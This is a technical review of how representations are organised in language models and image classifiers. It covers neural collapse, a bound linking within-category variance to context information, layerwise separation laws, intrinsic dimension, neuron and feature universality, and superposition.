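With two categories, and if the context never affects the choice within a category, only the difference $\bar w_1-\bar w_2$ matters for the loss. The two vectors produce that difference with the smallest total squared norm when they point in opposite directions, with lengths in the ratio $n_2:n_1$. In this example, the determiners' vector would be 100 times as long as the nouns'. Under SELI, by contrast, lengths depend on how many examples a class has. For more than two categories, the theory gives a tendency, not an exact ratio.

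The classifier weights of four models (GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5) showed the predicted trend. Categories with more tokens had shorter average vectors in all 24 comparisons, with a median correlation of $-0.54$. The relation held after controlling for how much text each category accounts for, but it was far weaker than the exact relation given by the two-category formula.

Weight decay may not be the cause, however. Averages of many varied vectors tend to be short anyway, because the differences between the vectors cancel out. The natural test would be to train models with different amounts of weight decay, which the study acknowledges it did not do.

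### How much spread a category needs

The more important claim is that some variation must remain within a category if the model uses context to choose between its members. The 14-model study proves this for a category with two tokens, $a$ and $b$.

Let $u=w_a-w_b$, with length at most $R$. Given that the next token is one of the two, the model chooses $a$ with probability $q(h)=1/(1+e^{-u\cdot h})$. Let $\bar q$ be the average of $q$ over contexts. Let $I$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's choice in each context from its average choice. This measures how much the context reveals about which token comes next. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the representations from their mean. Then

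$$D\;\ge\;\frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. The divergence in each context is at most $\frac{(q-\bar q)^2}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}$. Averaging over contexts gives $\operatorname{Var}(q)\ge\bar q(1-\bar q)\,I$.
2. The logistic function has a slope of at most $\frac14$. The probabilities can therefore vary only if the scores vary more: $\operatorname{Var}(q)\le\frac{1}{16}\operatorname{Var}(u\cdot h)$.
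3. A score difference cannot vary by more than the length of $u$ allows, so $\operatorname{Var}(u\cdot h)\le R^2D$.

For example, if a category consists of "he" and "she", and "he" has a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and "she" does in the other half, then $\bar q=0.5$ and $I\approx0.37$, and the bound gives $D\ge1.47/R^2$. The exact requirement is higher, since the score difference has to be $2.20$ in half of the contexts and $-2.20$ in the others, which takes a $D$ of at least $4.83/R^2$. If the context gave no information about which of the two words to expect, $I$ would be zero and the category could collapse to a point.

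For larger categories the bound is a conjecture, and it would be very weak. The study estimates that the constant for a category of about 500 tokens would be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller.

The study concludes that storing information about context requires variation within classes, but the bound alone does not rule out collapse within tokens. The bound concerns variation within a *category*, whereas neural collapse concerns variation within a single class, which here means a token. An image classifier with classes for two breeds of terrier can satisfy the bound while both breeds are fully collapsed, because the distance between their class means provides the necessary variation.

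Ambiguous contexts rule out neural collapse. In the example, "he" follows one kind of context nine times as often as the other. The class of "he" must then contain two kinds of representation, because the model has to make different predictions for the two kinds of context. At the minimum of the loss, 36% of the variance in the score difference lies within the classes of "he" and "she", and 64% lies between their means.

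### Testing the link with information

The 14-model study also tested whether token means vary more within categories that need more information from context. It estimated $I$ for each category in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5, with categories defined by k-means or by part of speech. The variation correlated with $I$ in all 16 combinations of model and grouping. For k-means with 20 or 50 categories and for parts of speech, the rank correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.85.

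The correlation could be circular, since the estimate of $I$ and the geometry come from the same model. Two checks make this less likely. Estimating the information from word counts in the text instead gave a partial correlation of 0.68. For parts of speech, the information estimated in one model predicted the variation in another for all 12 ordered pairs of models, with a median correlation of 0.76. The number of likely alternatives in a category mattered much less than how much the context helps to choose among them.

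In a more direct test, the study checked the inequality on 286 pairs of tokens and found that it always held. The inequality is a theorem, so a violation would only have revealed an error in the calculation. The variance of the scores was typically 21 times the lower bound, so the bound leaves most of the variance unexplained.

Variation within tokens, which makes up 79 to 91% of the total, showed no consistent correlation with $I$. The study's explanation is that this variation also helps the model choose among tokens outside the category. That is plausible, because a last-layer representation has to determine the whole distribution over the vocabulary. Still, the correlations support the information account mainly for the much smaller share of variation that comes from token identity.

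### Category structure during training

Public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show when these shares develop. In the Pythia models, differences between categories initially account for about 3% of the variance. The share jumps between updates 32 and 64 and peaks at 15 to 21% by update 512. This rise overlaps with the period in which the models first learn the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs.

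The category share then falls to about 6% between updates 4,000 and 32,000, while the context share rises from about two-thirds to more than 83%. In four of six model sizes, the category share later recovers by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, it rises from 6.5% to 11.4% by the end of training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it instead falls to 4.6%, and the study does not explain why.

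In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the category share rose from 0.2% to 20.1% after 1 billion tokens and fell to 8.3% after 21 billion. It recovered to 12.4% after 1.3 trillion, then slipped to 10.8% by 4 trillion. The results met three of the four criteria fixed in advance. The fourth required a standard measure of variation within categories to end at least 1.3 times as high as its early minimum, but the ratio was 1.21.

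The main analysis could favour a late recovery because it forms its categories from the final checkpoint, and these fit later checkpoints better than mid-training ones. Using parts of speech as the categories avoids this problem and gave the same pattern in OLMo-2, with a peak of 12.8%, a low of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%. The return of category structure therefore seems real, at least in this model, but modest.

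In their artificial languages, Zhao and colleagues found that early semantic structure later gave way to collapse. Pythia and OLMo-2 trained mostly on new text, so their partial recovery does not refute this finding, but it shows that the eventual collapse in the artificial languages is a poor guide to ordinary pretraining.

### Unfinished collapse or stored information

If variation within tokens is unfinished collapse, it should shrink as training continues. In Pythia, the share of variation due to context instead rose for most of training, while the loss on new text kept falling. Wu and Papyan report the contrary trend, but their measure falls when vectors grow longer, so their result cannot settle the question until someone recalculates it with $k=0$. On the present evidence, variation within tokens in large models during ordinary pretraining is better described as stored information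 than as unfinished collapse.

However, finding information in the variation does not show that the model needs it. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained an image classifier on the five merged labels until convergence. The representations seemed to have collapsed, but clustering the small remaining differences recovered the original ten classes, even though the network did not need to tell apart the classes within each pair. A language model could likewise carry information about its contexts that does not help its predictions.

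If the variation is unfinished collapse, all contexts that precede the same token should eventually share a representation. If it is stored information, only contexts with the same probabilities for *all* next tokens should come together. The subspace collapse in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* favours the second prediction, since the small models there still kept the differences needed to predict unequal frequencies.

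The open question for large models is how much of the context share comes from differences between contexts with the same next-token probabilities. Researchers could test this cleanly with an artificial language whose probabilities are known. They could write many differently worded contexts with identical next-token probabilities, mix them with contexts whose probabilities differ, and follow both groups through training. They could also replace each last-layer representation with the average over all contexts that share its probabilities. If the distances between those contexts keep shrinking and the replacement does not raise the loss, that part of the variation was unfinished collapse. If replacing representations with the average for each next token does raise the loss, the model was using the differences between contexts with different probabilities.

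## How representations change from layer to layer

Neural collapse concerns only the last layer, but image classifiers also show regular patterns in the layers before it. Each layer tends to increase the separation between classes by about the same factor, and the representations usually spread over more dimensions in the early layers and fewer in the later ones. Researchers have looked for both patterns in language models.

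### Equal steps in image classifiers

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how well each layer of a classifier separates the classes. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class variation from NC1, now computed for any layer, and let $\Sigma_B$ describe how the class means vary around the global mean. The separation fuzziness of the layer is

$$D=\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\big),$$

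where $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ. $D$ is small when the classes are tight and far apart. If $D_0$ is the fuzziness of the raw pictures and $D_l$ the fuzziness after $l$ layers, the law is

$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

In a 20-layer network trained with Adam, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its initial value by the last-layer representation.

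The main evidence comes from nine plain, fully connected networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers, trained on 1,000 FashionMNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The correlation between $\log D_l$ and the layer number ranged from −0.997 to −1.000. But any smooth decline gives a high correlation. A 20-layer network whose steps grew steadily until the last was 1.7 times the first would still have a correlation of −0.997. He and Su also tried five or seven learning rates for each network and kept the one whose results fitted the law best.

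One of their comparisons shows how close to −1 the correlation must be to support the law. They trained one 20-layer network on CIFAR10 in the normal way and another in two stages, first the lower ten layers and then the upper ten. Both classified every training picture correctly. The correlation was −0.997 in the normal network and −0.971 in the other, and they count the second as a failure of the law. The normal network was also more accurate on new pictures (23.9% against 19.7%, both poor because the training set was so small).

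The law appeared at about epoch 100 of 600, while the fuzziness of the last layer kept falling until after epoch 400. The law therefore doesn't require collapse to be complete, which makes it a better candidate than neural collapse for transfer to language models. But without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs across a batch of examples, the law was often unclear. It was less exact in convolutional networks, and in residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer.

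*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) derives a similar constant rate for networks made only of linear layers. This supports He and Su's law only indirectly, because the paper uses a different measure of compression, and He and Su note that linear transformations leave their own measure roughly unchanged.

The law did not hold in He and Su's one test on text, whether they represented a sentence by its first token or by the average of all its tokens. They fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as positive or negative, with 500 training sentences per class. This task has two balanced classes and one label per sentence, so the large vocabulary and ambiguous contexts of language modelling cannot explain the failure. He and Su suggest that BERT's layers build up features of tokens rather than of whole sentences.

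### The version for language models

Two years later, *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) reported a similar law for more than a dozen models, including GPT-2, several versions of Llama and Mistral, and two architectures that don't use a transformer's attention, Mamba and RWKV.

To get this result they had to replace the measure. When they treated each next token as a class and computed the separation fuzziness, it fell from layer to layer but not by a clear constant factor. They suspect that the cause is the excess of tokens over dimensions, together with near-identical contexts that continue differently. The new measure uses the number that each token has in the vocabulary. For each layer, they fit a linear regression that predicts the number $x$ of the next token from the current representation $h$, so that $\hat x=w\cdot h+b$. The prediction residual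 is the share of the variance that the regression fails to explain:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\sum(x-\hat x)^2}{\sum(x-\bar x)^2},\qquad \mathrm{PR}_l\approx\rho^{\,l-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1.$$

The paper's text gives correlations of −0.983 to −0.997 between $\log\mathrm{PR}_l$ and the layer number, while the caption of its main plot lists −0.988 to −0.999. A model with 32 layers could have a correlation of −0.988 even if the last step were 3.6 times as large as the first.

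The decline is also much smaller than in classifiers. For GPT-1, $\rho$ is about 0.993, so over its 12 layers the residual falls by only about 7%. Over such a small range, an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so the data provide little evidence for an exponential law over a linear one.

A token's number seems an odd thing to predict, since it is only a label. But the numbering is not arbitrary. Most of these models use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary as follows:

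1. Start with single characters (or bytes), which get the lowest numbers.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text.
3. Merge this pair into a new token and give it the next free number.
4. Repeat until the vocabulary is full.

If "t" and "h" are the most common neighbours, "th" is an early token, and "the" soon follows. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, "the" with a space before it is number 262. Words that the procedure assembles last have high numbers and are mostly rare. Token numbers don't match frequency perfectly, because a fragment such as "th" can have a low number yet seldom occur by itself once the procedure has merged it into longer tokens.

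The regression therefore largely predicts how rare the next token will be. Suppose a comma, number 11 in GPT-2's vocabulary, follows a context three times in four, and a rare name, number 40,000, follows otherwise. The best prediction is about 10,008, which is neither token's number. From this we can infer that a rare token is fairly likely, but not which one.

He and Su tested the role of the numbering by shuffling it. The residual still fell from layer to layer, but the law was no longer very clear. This result still supports the weaker claim that later layers make the next token easier to predict with a linear model. The claim that every layer contributes an equal factor depends on a numbering that carries information about frequency, and may describe little more than how a model works out the next token's rarity. Shuffling the numbers only among tokens of similar frequency would test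 this. If the law still held, frequency would be enough to explain it.

The evidence for the law also depends on the text used to test it. For each model, He and Su tried eight collections of text and reported the one with the strongest correlation. On one of the eight, RedPajama, the law was unclear in all four models they show. A law that holds only on selected text is less universal than they claim, though they see the RedPajama result as a sign that the test requires suitable text.

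BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, did not follow the law when the regression predicted the next token, but a noisy version of the law appeared when it predicted hidden tokens, the task these models are trained on. In T5, which learns to fill in longer gaps, the law did not appear with either target. Regular progress through the layers, where it exists, is therefore progress towards the model's own training target. This also fits the early failure with BERT, which had learned to fill in hidden tokens long before its brief training on sentiment.

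### Intrinsic dimension in convolutional classifiers

Researchers can also compare layers without labels by measuring the intrinsic dimension of each layer's representations. This is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point in the set without losing much information. Points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although each has three coordinates.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. If points are evenly spread at this small scale, the chance that the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the nearest is $\mu^{-d}$. The most likely value of $d$ for $N$ points is then

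$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

The median ratio of the two distances is 2 in one dimension, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. High dimensions are hard to measure because the ratio changes so little between them, and Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds.

They applied the method to 14 convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, using pictures from one class at a time. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 at about 20 to 40% of the network's depth, then fell steadily. The last hidden layers have 512 to 4,096 units, but their dimension was between 12 and 25 when measured on about 2,000 pictures from all classes. Networks with a lower final dimension made fewer errors on new pictures, with a correlation of 0.94. The rise and fall did not occur in an untrained network, and the final dimension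 remained high after training on shuffled labels.

The result with shuffled labels shows that low intrinsic dimension is different from neural collapse, which does occur with random labels. The estimate of intrinsic dimension depends only on ratios of distances, so if every class shrinks tenfold towards its mean, the intrinsic dimension within each class stays the same, while the separation fuzziness falls to a hundredth of its value.

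It is less clear why the dimension rises at first. *Prune and distill* (2022), which found a similar rise and fall along the visual cortex of rats, reports Ansuini and colleagues' conjecture that early layers remove low-level information such as brightness and contrast. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) offers an explanation for how removing information could raise the estimated dimension. If the data vary far more along one coordinate than along all the others, the estimate can be close to 1 whatever the true dimension. A network that shrinks this coordinate lets the others affect the estimate. The early rise may therefore come partly from the measurement, though the later fall is harder to explain this way.

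### Intrinsic dimension in transformers

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that the layers of a transformer are easier to compare than those of a convolutional network because they all have the same width. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in two families of transformers: ESM-2, which fills in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and image GPT, which predicts pictures one pixel at a time.

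In both the image GPT and protein models, the dimension peaked early, as in the classifiers, but did not then fall steadily to the last layer. In the largest image GPT, it reached 32, dropped to 22 at about 40% of the depth, and then rose to a second, lower peak. In the protein models, it fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose almost to its input value at the end. Valeriani and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

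They also measured what share of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours in each layer belonged to the same ImageNet class as the picture. Image GPT never saw these labels in training. The share was highest at about 40% of the depth, where the dimension was lowest, and reached 35% in the largest model (chance would be about 0.3%, with 300 classes). The minimum dimension, 22, is also within the range that Ansuini and colleagues measured at the end of supervised classifiers. So image GPT seems to form the kind of representation that a classifier has in its last layer midway through the network, and then turn it back into pixels.

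For language models, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give a different account in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token representations for 20-token passages in five models, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. In all five, the dimension had a pronounced peak across the layers. The peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 in four of the models, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. It was much weaker when the tokens were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak.

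Small classifiers trained on each layer came close to their best performance by the peak in dimension, whether they were detecting swapped words, implausible sentences and toxic comments or judging the sentiment of film reviews. Meanwhile, information about sentence length declined. In these models, abstract information becomes available where the dimension is high, whereas Valeriani and colleagues found it where the dimension was low. In their preliminary test on Llama 2, a sentence's neighbours also shared its sentiment most often at a minimum of the dimension.

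Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain part of the conflict, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and judged layers by nearest neighbours. This is plausible because a trained classifier can find a property that accounts for a small part of the differences between representations, whereas nearest neighbours reveal only properties that dominate the distances. A model could compute a sentence's sentiment at the peak, then discard enough other detail that sentiment determines which sentences are close together.

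Some evidence also suggested that better models have an earlier peak. The peak's starting layer had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the loss, but the 15 data points came from only five models, each tested on three collections of text. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found something similar within one model's training, as the initial phase of abstraction took up fewer layers over time. They also report that layers with a high intrinsic dimension better predicted the brain activity of people exposed to language.

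### Image models with the objective of a language model

Image GPT helps separate the effects of data and objective, because it learns from pictures with the objective of a language model. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained it on low-resolution ImageNet pictures, without labels or built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A linear classifier on its representations reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR10, better than a convolutional network trained with labels. Valeriani and colleagues note that the best layers for this classification were in the middle of the network.

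In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the representations from each layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, such as classifying and clustering passages. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last, by 2 to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. They then tested five vision transformers on ImageNet classes. In four, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, was most accurate in its middle layers. The table also includes the models studied by Valeriani and colleagues.

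| Model | Data | Training target | Best layers for other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | pictures | class label | last |
| DINOv2 | pictures | matching altered copies of a picture | last |
| BEiT, MAE | pictures | hidden patches | last |
| AIM | pictures | next patch | middle |
| Image GPT | pictures | next pixel | middle |
| ESM-2 | proteins | hidden amino acids | middle |
| BERT | text | hidden tokens | middle |
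| Pythia, Mamba | text | next token | middle |

Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next element makes its middle layers the best, whatever the data. AIM and image GPT are good evidence that models trained on images can show this pattern too. But the middle layers are also the best in BERT and ESM-2, which do not predict the next element. ViT is a weak comparison because it was trained on the same task used to test it.

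A simpler account is that the last layers specialise in the training target, which makes their representations poor for other purposes when the target is a detail such as a pixel or a token. This agrees with the comparison of nine losses on one image classifier, in which the choice of loss changed only the later layers. The account can also fit MAE, because a separate network does the reconstruction and researchers discard it before testing. BEiT is harder to explain, because it has no such network and still improves up to its last layer.

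Skean and colleagues describe the middle layers of a next-token model as compressing representations, which seems to contradict the peak in dimension that Cheng and colleagues found. Both groups studied Pythia, but they measured different things. Skean and colleagues used the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of $ZZ^\top$ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues, and the rows of $Z$ are the representations of all tokens in *one* passage. Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last-token representations of *many* passages. Adding the same long vector to every representation pushes the entropy towards zero but leaves all distances, and therefore the intrinsic dimension, unchanged. The same layer can therefore have low entropy and high intrinsic dimension.

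### Representations that serve later predictions

A transformer language model's middle layers have a further task that image classifiers lack, since attention lets later positions draw on them. Let $h_t^{(l)}$ be the representation at position $t$ in layer $l$, and let $L_s$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $s$. The gradient that shapes this representation is

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}+\sum_{s>t}\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}.$$

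The sum is zero in the last layer, because no further attention follows. In every earlier layer, training also reinforces whatever in $h_t^{(l)}$ helps predict later tokens. In a sentence that begins "The keys that the man lost", knowing that "keys" is plural does little to help the model predict the next word, "that", but it helps several words later, when the model predicts "was" or "were".

This does not prove that models prepare for later tokens at the expense of the next one, because the features that help predict the next token may also be useful later. To distinguish these possibilities, one can train a second model without the gradients from later predictions. Each representation is then trained only on its own prediction, though later positions can still read it. If the second model is worse at predicting later tokens, the first had been preparing for them.

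He and Su provide some indirect evidence. In GPT-2, Llama 3, RWKV and Mamba, they used the representation at each layer to predict the IDs of neighbouring tokens. With depth, predictions of the current and previous tokens got worse, while those of the next two tokens improved. The improvement two tokens ahead could be a sign of preparation. But it could also arise because knowing the next token helps to predict the one after it, especially its frequency, and a token's ID mostly reflects its frequency. Preparation also can't explain any improvement in the last layer, since that layer's output isn't used at later positions.

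### Choosing a layer to study

The last layer of an image classifier is a sensible default for studying classes. In a language model, the last layer is the right place to study how the model predicts the next token, but a property missing there may have been present and in use ten layers earlier. A researcher who looks for sentiment or grammatical number only in the last layer could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent it.

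No fixed depth can replace this default. In models with 32 layers, the peak in intrinsic dimension starts well before the middle layer in Llama 3 and after it in OPT. Studies also differ on how to use intrinsic dimension to choose a layer. Valeriani and colleagues recommend the layers where it is lowest, while the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest using those where it peaks. Testing every layer is safer, provided the researcher chooses the best layer on one part of the data and reports its score on another, because the best of 32 scores on the same data will be too high by chance. The researcher also has to choose between the last token and the average over all tokens, because the best layer can differ between the two.

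He and Su conclude instead that all layers matter equally and that researchers should interpret them together. Even if the law of equal steps holds, it describes only progress in predicting the next token. Cheng and colleagues found that what a layer represents changes markedly during the high-dimensional phase, which a steady decline in the prediction residual would not reveal.

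## Neurons, features and circuits in both kinds of model

The best-known claims about the internal parts of neural networks come from work on one image classifier, InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative, but the claims cover neural networks in general, so it is fair to test them on language models.

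### Curve detectors

A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which may or may not coincide with a single neuron. Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. For these neurons, the three claims become predictions that an experiment could contradict:

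- *Features.* Each neuron should respond to curves at its own orientation and to little else. ImageNet pictures that strongly activated a neuron did contain such curves, and straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the team rotated a picture, one neuron's activation faded and that of the next in the family grew. They could not exclude rare or weak responses to something else.
- *Circuits.* The weights should amount to a readable algorithm. Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of a similar orientation, laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. The team set all the weights by hand according to this description, and the result behaved much like the original.
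- *Universality.* Separately trained networks should contain the same detectors. The team found them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and saw a few low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

The evidence for the first two predictions is strong, at least for curve detectors. The universality claim matters most for transfer, but Olah and colleagues call their evidence for it anecdotal. They also warn that correlated neurons need not represent the same feature. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often respond to the same pictures.

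### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, checked every neuron instead of looking for familiar ones. They compared five copies of a medium-sized GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron $i$ in one copy, they found the neuron $j$ in each other copy $m$ whose activations correlated with it most. They then subtracted the best correlation $\bar\rho$ that they could get after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer:

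$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}-\max_j\bar\rho^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big).$$

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues say, but the conditions favoured high correlations because the copies had the same architecture and training text.

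The recurring neurons were mostly inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. Many responded to one word, and others to medical text or to a comma just before the current token. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responded most to the letter by itself and somewhat less to tokens beginning with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints, and that removing them significantly raises the loss.

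This 1.3% and the curve detector findings come from different methods, so comparing them doesn't show that neurons recur less in language models. Olah and colleagues looked for particular features they already knew, mostly in early layers, while Gurnee and colleagues counted all neurons at all depths. Earlier comparisons of whole image networks also gave mixed results. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to several ResNets trained from different seeds.

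### Directions that recur

A feature can recur even when no neuron does. Suppose two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary equally. Model A gives each its own neuron, while the two neurons of model B compute

$$n_1=\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

No neuron in B correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in A. If each neuron mixed $k$ features equally, the best correlation would be $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.25 for sixteen. But both of A's features are still present in B as directions. For example, $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ equals $f_1$ exactly. The next layer can therefore use the features equally well in either model.

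The GPT-2 result therefore shows that few features have a dedicated neuron in every copy. It is little evidence of how many features recur as directions, particularly because the subtraction removes any similarity that remains after random mixing.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared directions using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They studied a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer and a Mamba model of similar size, both trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. For each unit in Pythia, they found the best-correlated unit anywhere in Mamba.

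| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Dictionary features, Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Dictionary features, two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Dictionary features, two dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Dictionary features, random baseline | below 0.2 |
| Neurons, Pythia and Mamba | 0.291 |
| Neurons, random baseline | 0.078 |

Changing the architecture lowered the correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. Even between two dictionaries for the same model, the correlation was well below 1, so much of the remaining gap comes from the method. The contrast with neurons is less informative, because Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's neurons.

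These correlations may also overstate how much the two models have learned in common. Both receive the same tokens, so a feature that is active whenever the current token is "in" should recur in almost any network that preserves its input. Wang and colleagues observed that a higher correlation does not always mean a closer match in meaning, because the correlation also depends on how complex the feature is. A stricter comparison would leave out features that the current token alone can predict.

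They also compared circuits for induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The circuits in Mamba had a similar structure to those in transformers, except that Mamba often stores information about a token one position late.

Circuits also recur across image models, and the evidence for this is no longer only anecdotal. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries jointly on pairs of large vision models. A few hundred shared features per pair were enough to recover 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. They also transferred a class from one model to another without further training. However, hundreds of other shared features mattered to only one model in each pair, so two models can represent the same property while only one uses it to recognise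 a class.

None of this shows that the neuron is the basic unit. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. The 2020 claim allowed for this by defining features as directions, but that definition makes the claim harder to test. A layer has infinitely many directions, so a failure to find a feature may only mean that the search was poor.

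### Several meanings in one neuron

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

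Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the suggestion into a small model. Its input $x$ is a list of features, each of which is active with probability $p$ and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze $x$ into fewer dimensions and recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),\qquad L=\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With two equally important features and a single dimension, the model has two natural options.

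1. It can store only the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. The expected loss is the variance of the second feature, $\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$.
2. It can store the features in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$. When only one is active, the other's output would be negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the recovery is perfect. When both are active, they partly cancel, which costs $\frac13$ on average. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss is $\frac{p^2}{3}$.

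Sharing the dimension is better whenever $p<\frac47$. At $p=0.1$ its loss is about a ninth of the alternative's, and at $p=0.01$ about a hundredth. The benefit of representing an extra feature shrinks in proportion to $p$, while the loss from interference shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, so sparser features should produce more superposition.

In the larger toy models, features shared dimensions or neurons more when they were active less often. A model with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features when all five were constantly active. It stored four as two opposite pairs when each was active 20% of the time, and all five in a pentagon at 10%. Another model had 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when features were active 30% of the time, but every neuron mixed many features at 0.1%. As activity fell,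 the neurons that kept handling a single feature longest tended to be those for the most important features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

Mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Both neurons of model B above mix two features, although the model has as many dimensions as features. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) also cites a mathematical result that random initialisation can leave some neurons mixed even when neurons outnumber features.

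### Are features sparser in text?

Elhage and colleagues report that many early neurons in InceptionV1 correspond to clean features, while such neurons seem rare in large language models. If sparsity explains the difference, features should be rarer in text than in images. Under Zipf's law, a feature for the 10,000th most common token in GPT-2's vocabulary would be active about once in 114,000 tokens, whereas a feature for one ImageNet class would be active in about one picture in a thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

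But this comparison makes the theory look stronger than it is. A detector for dogs' heads is inactive at most positions even in a picture of a dog, and Elhage and colleagues assume that features are sparse in both kinds of data.

The order of the layers offers some indirect support. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, early layers of language models tend to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons dedicated to high-level features. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the curve detectors come early and the mixing of cars with dogs comes later. The difference would make sense if early layers mainly represent small pieces of the input, since curves and edges are common in pictures but most individual words and phrases are rare in text. This explanation is a guess based on a handful of examples.

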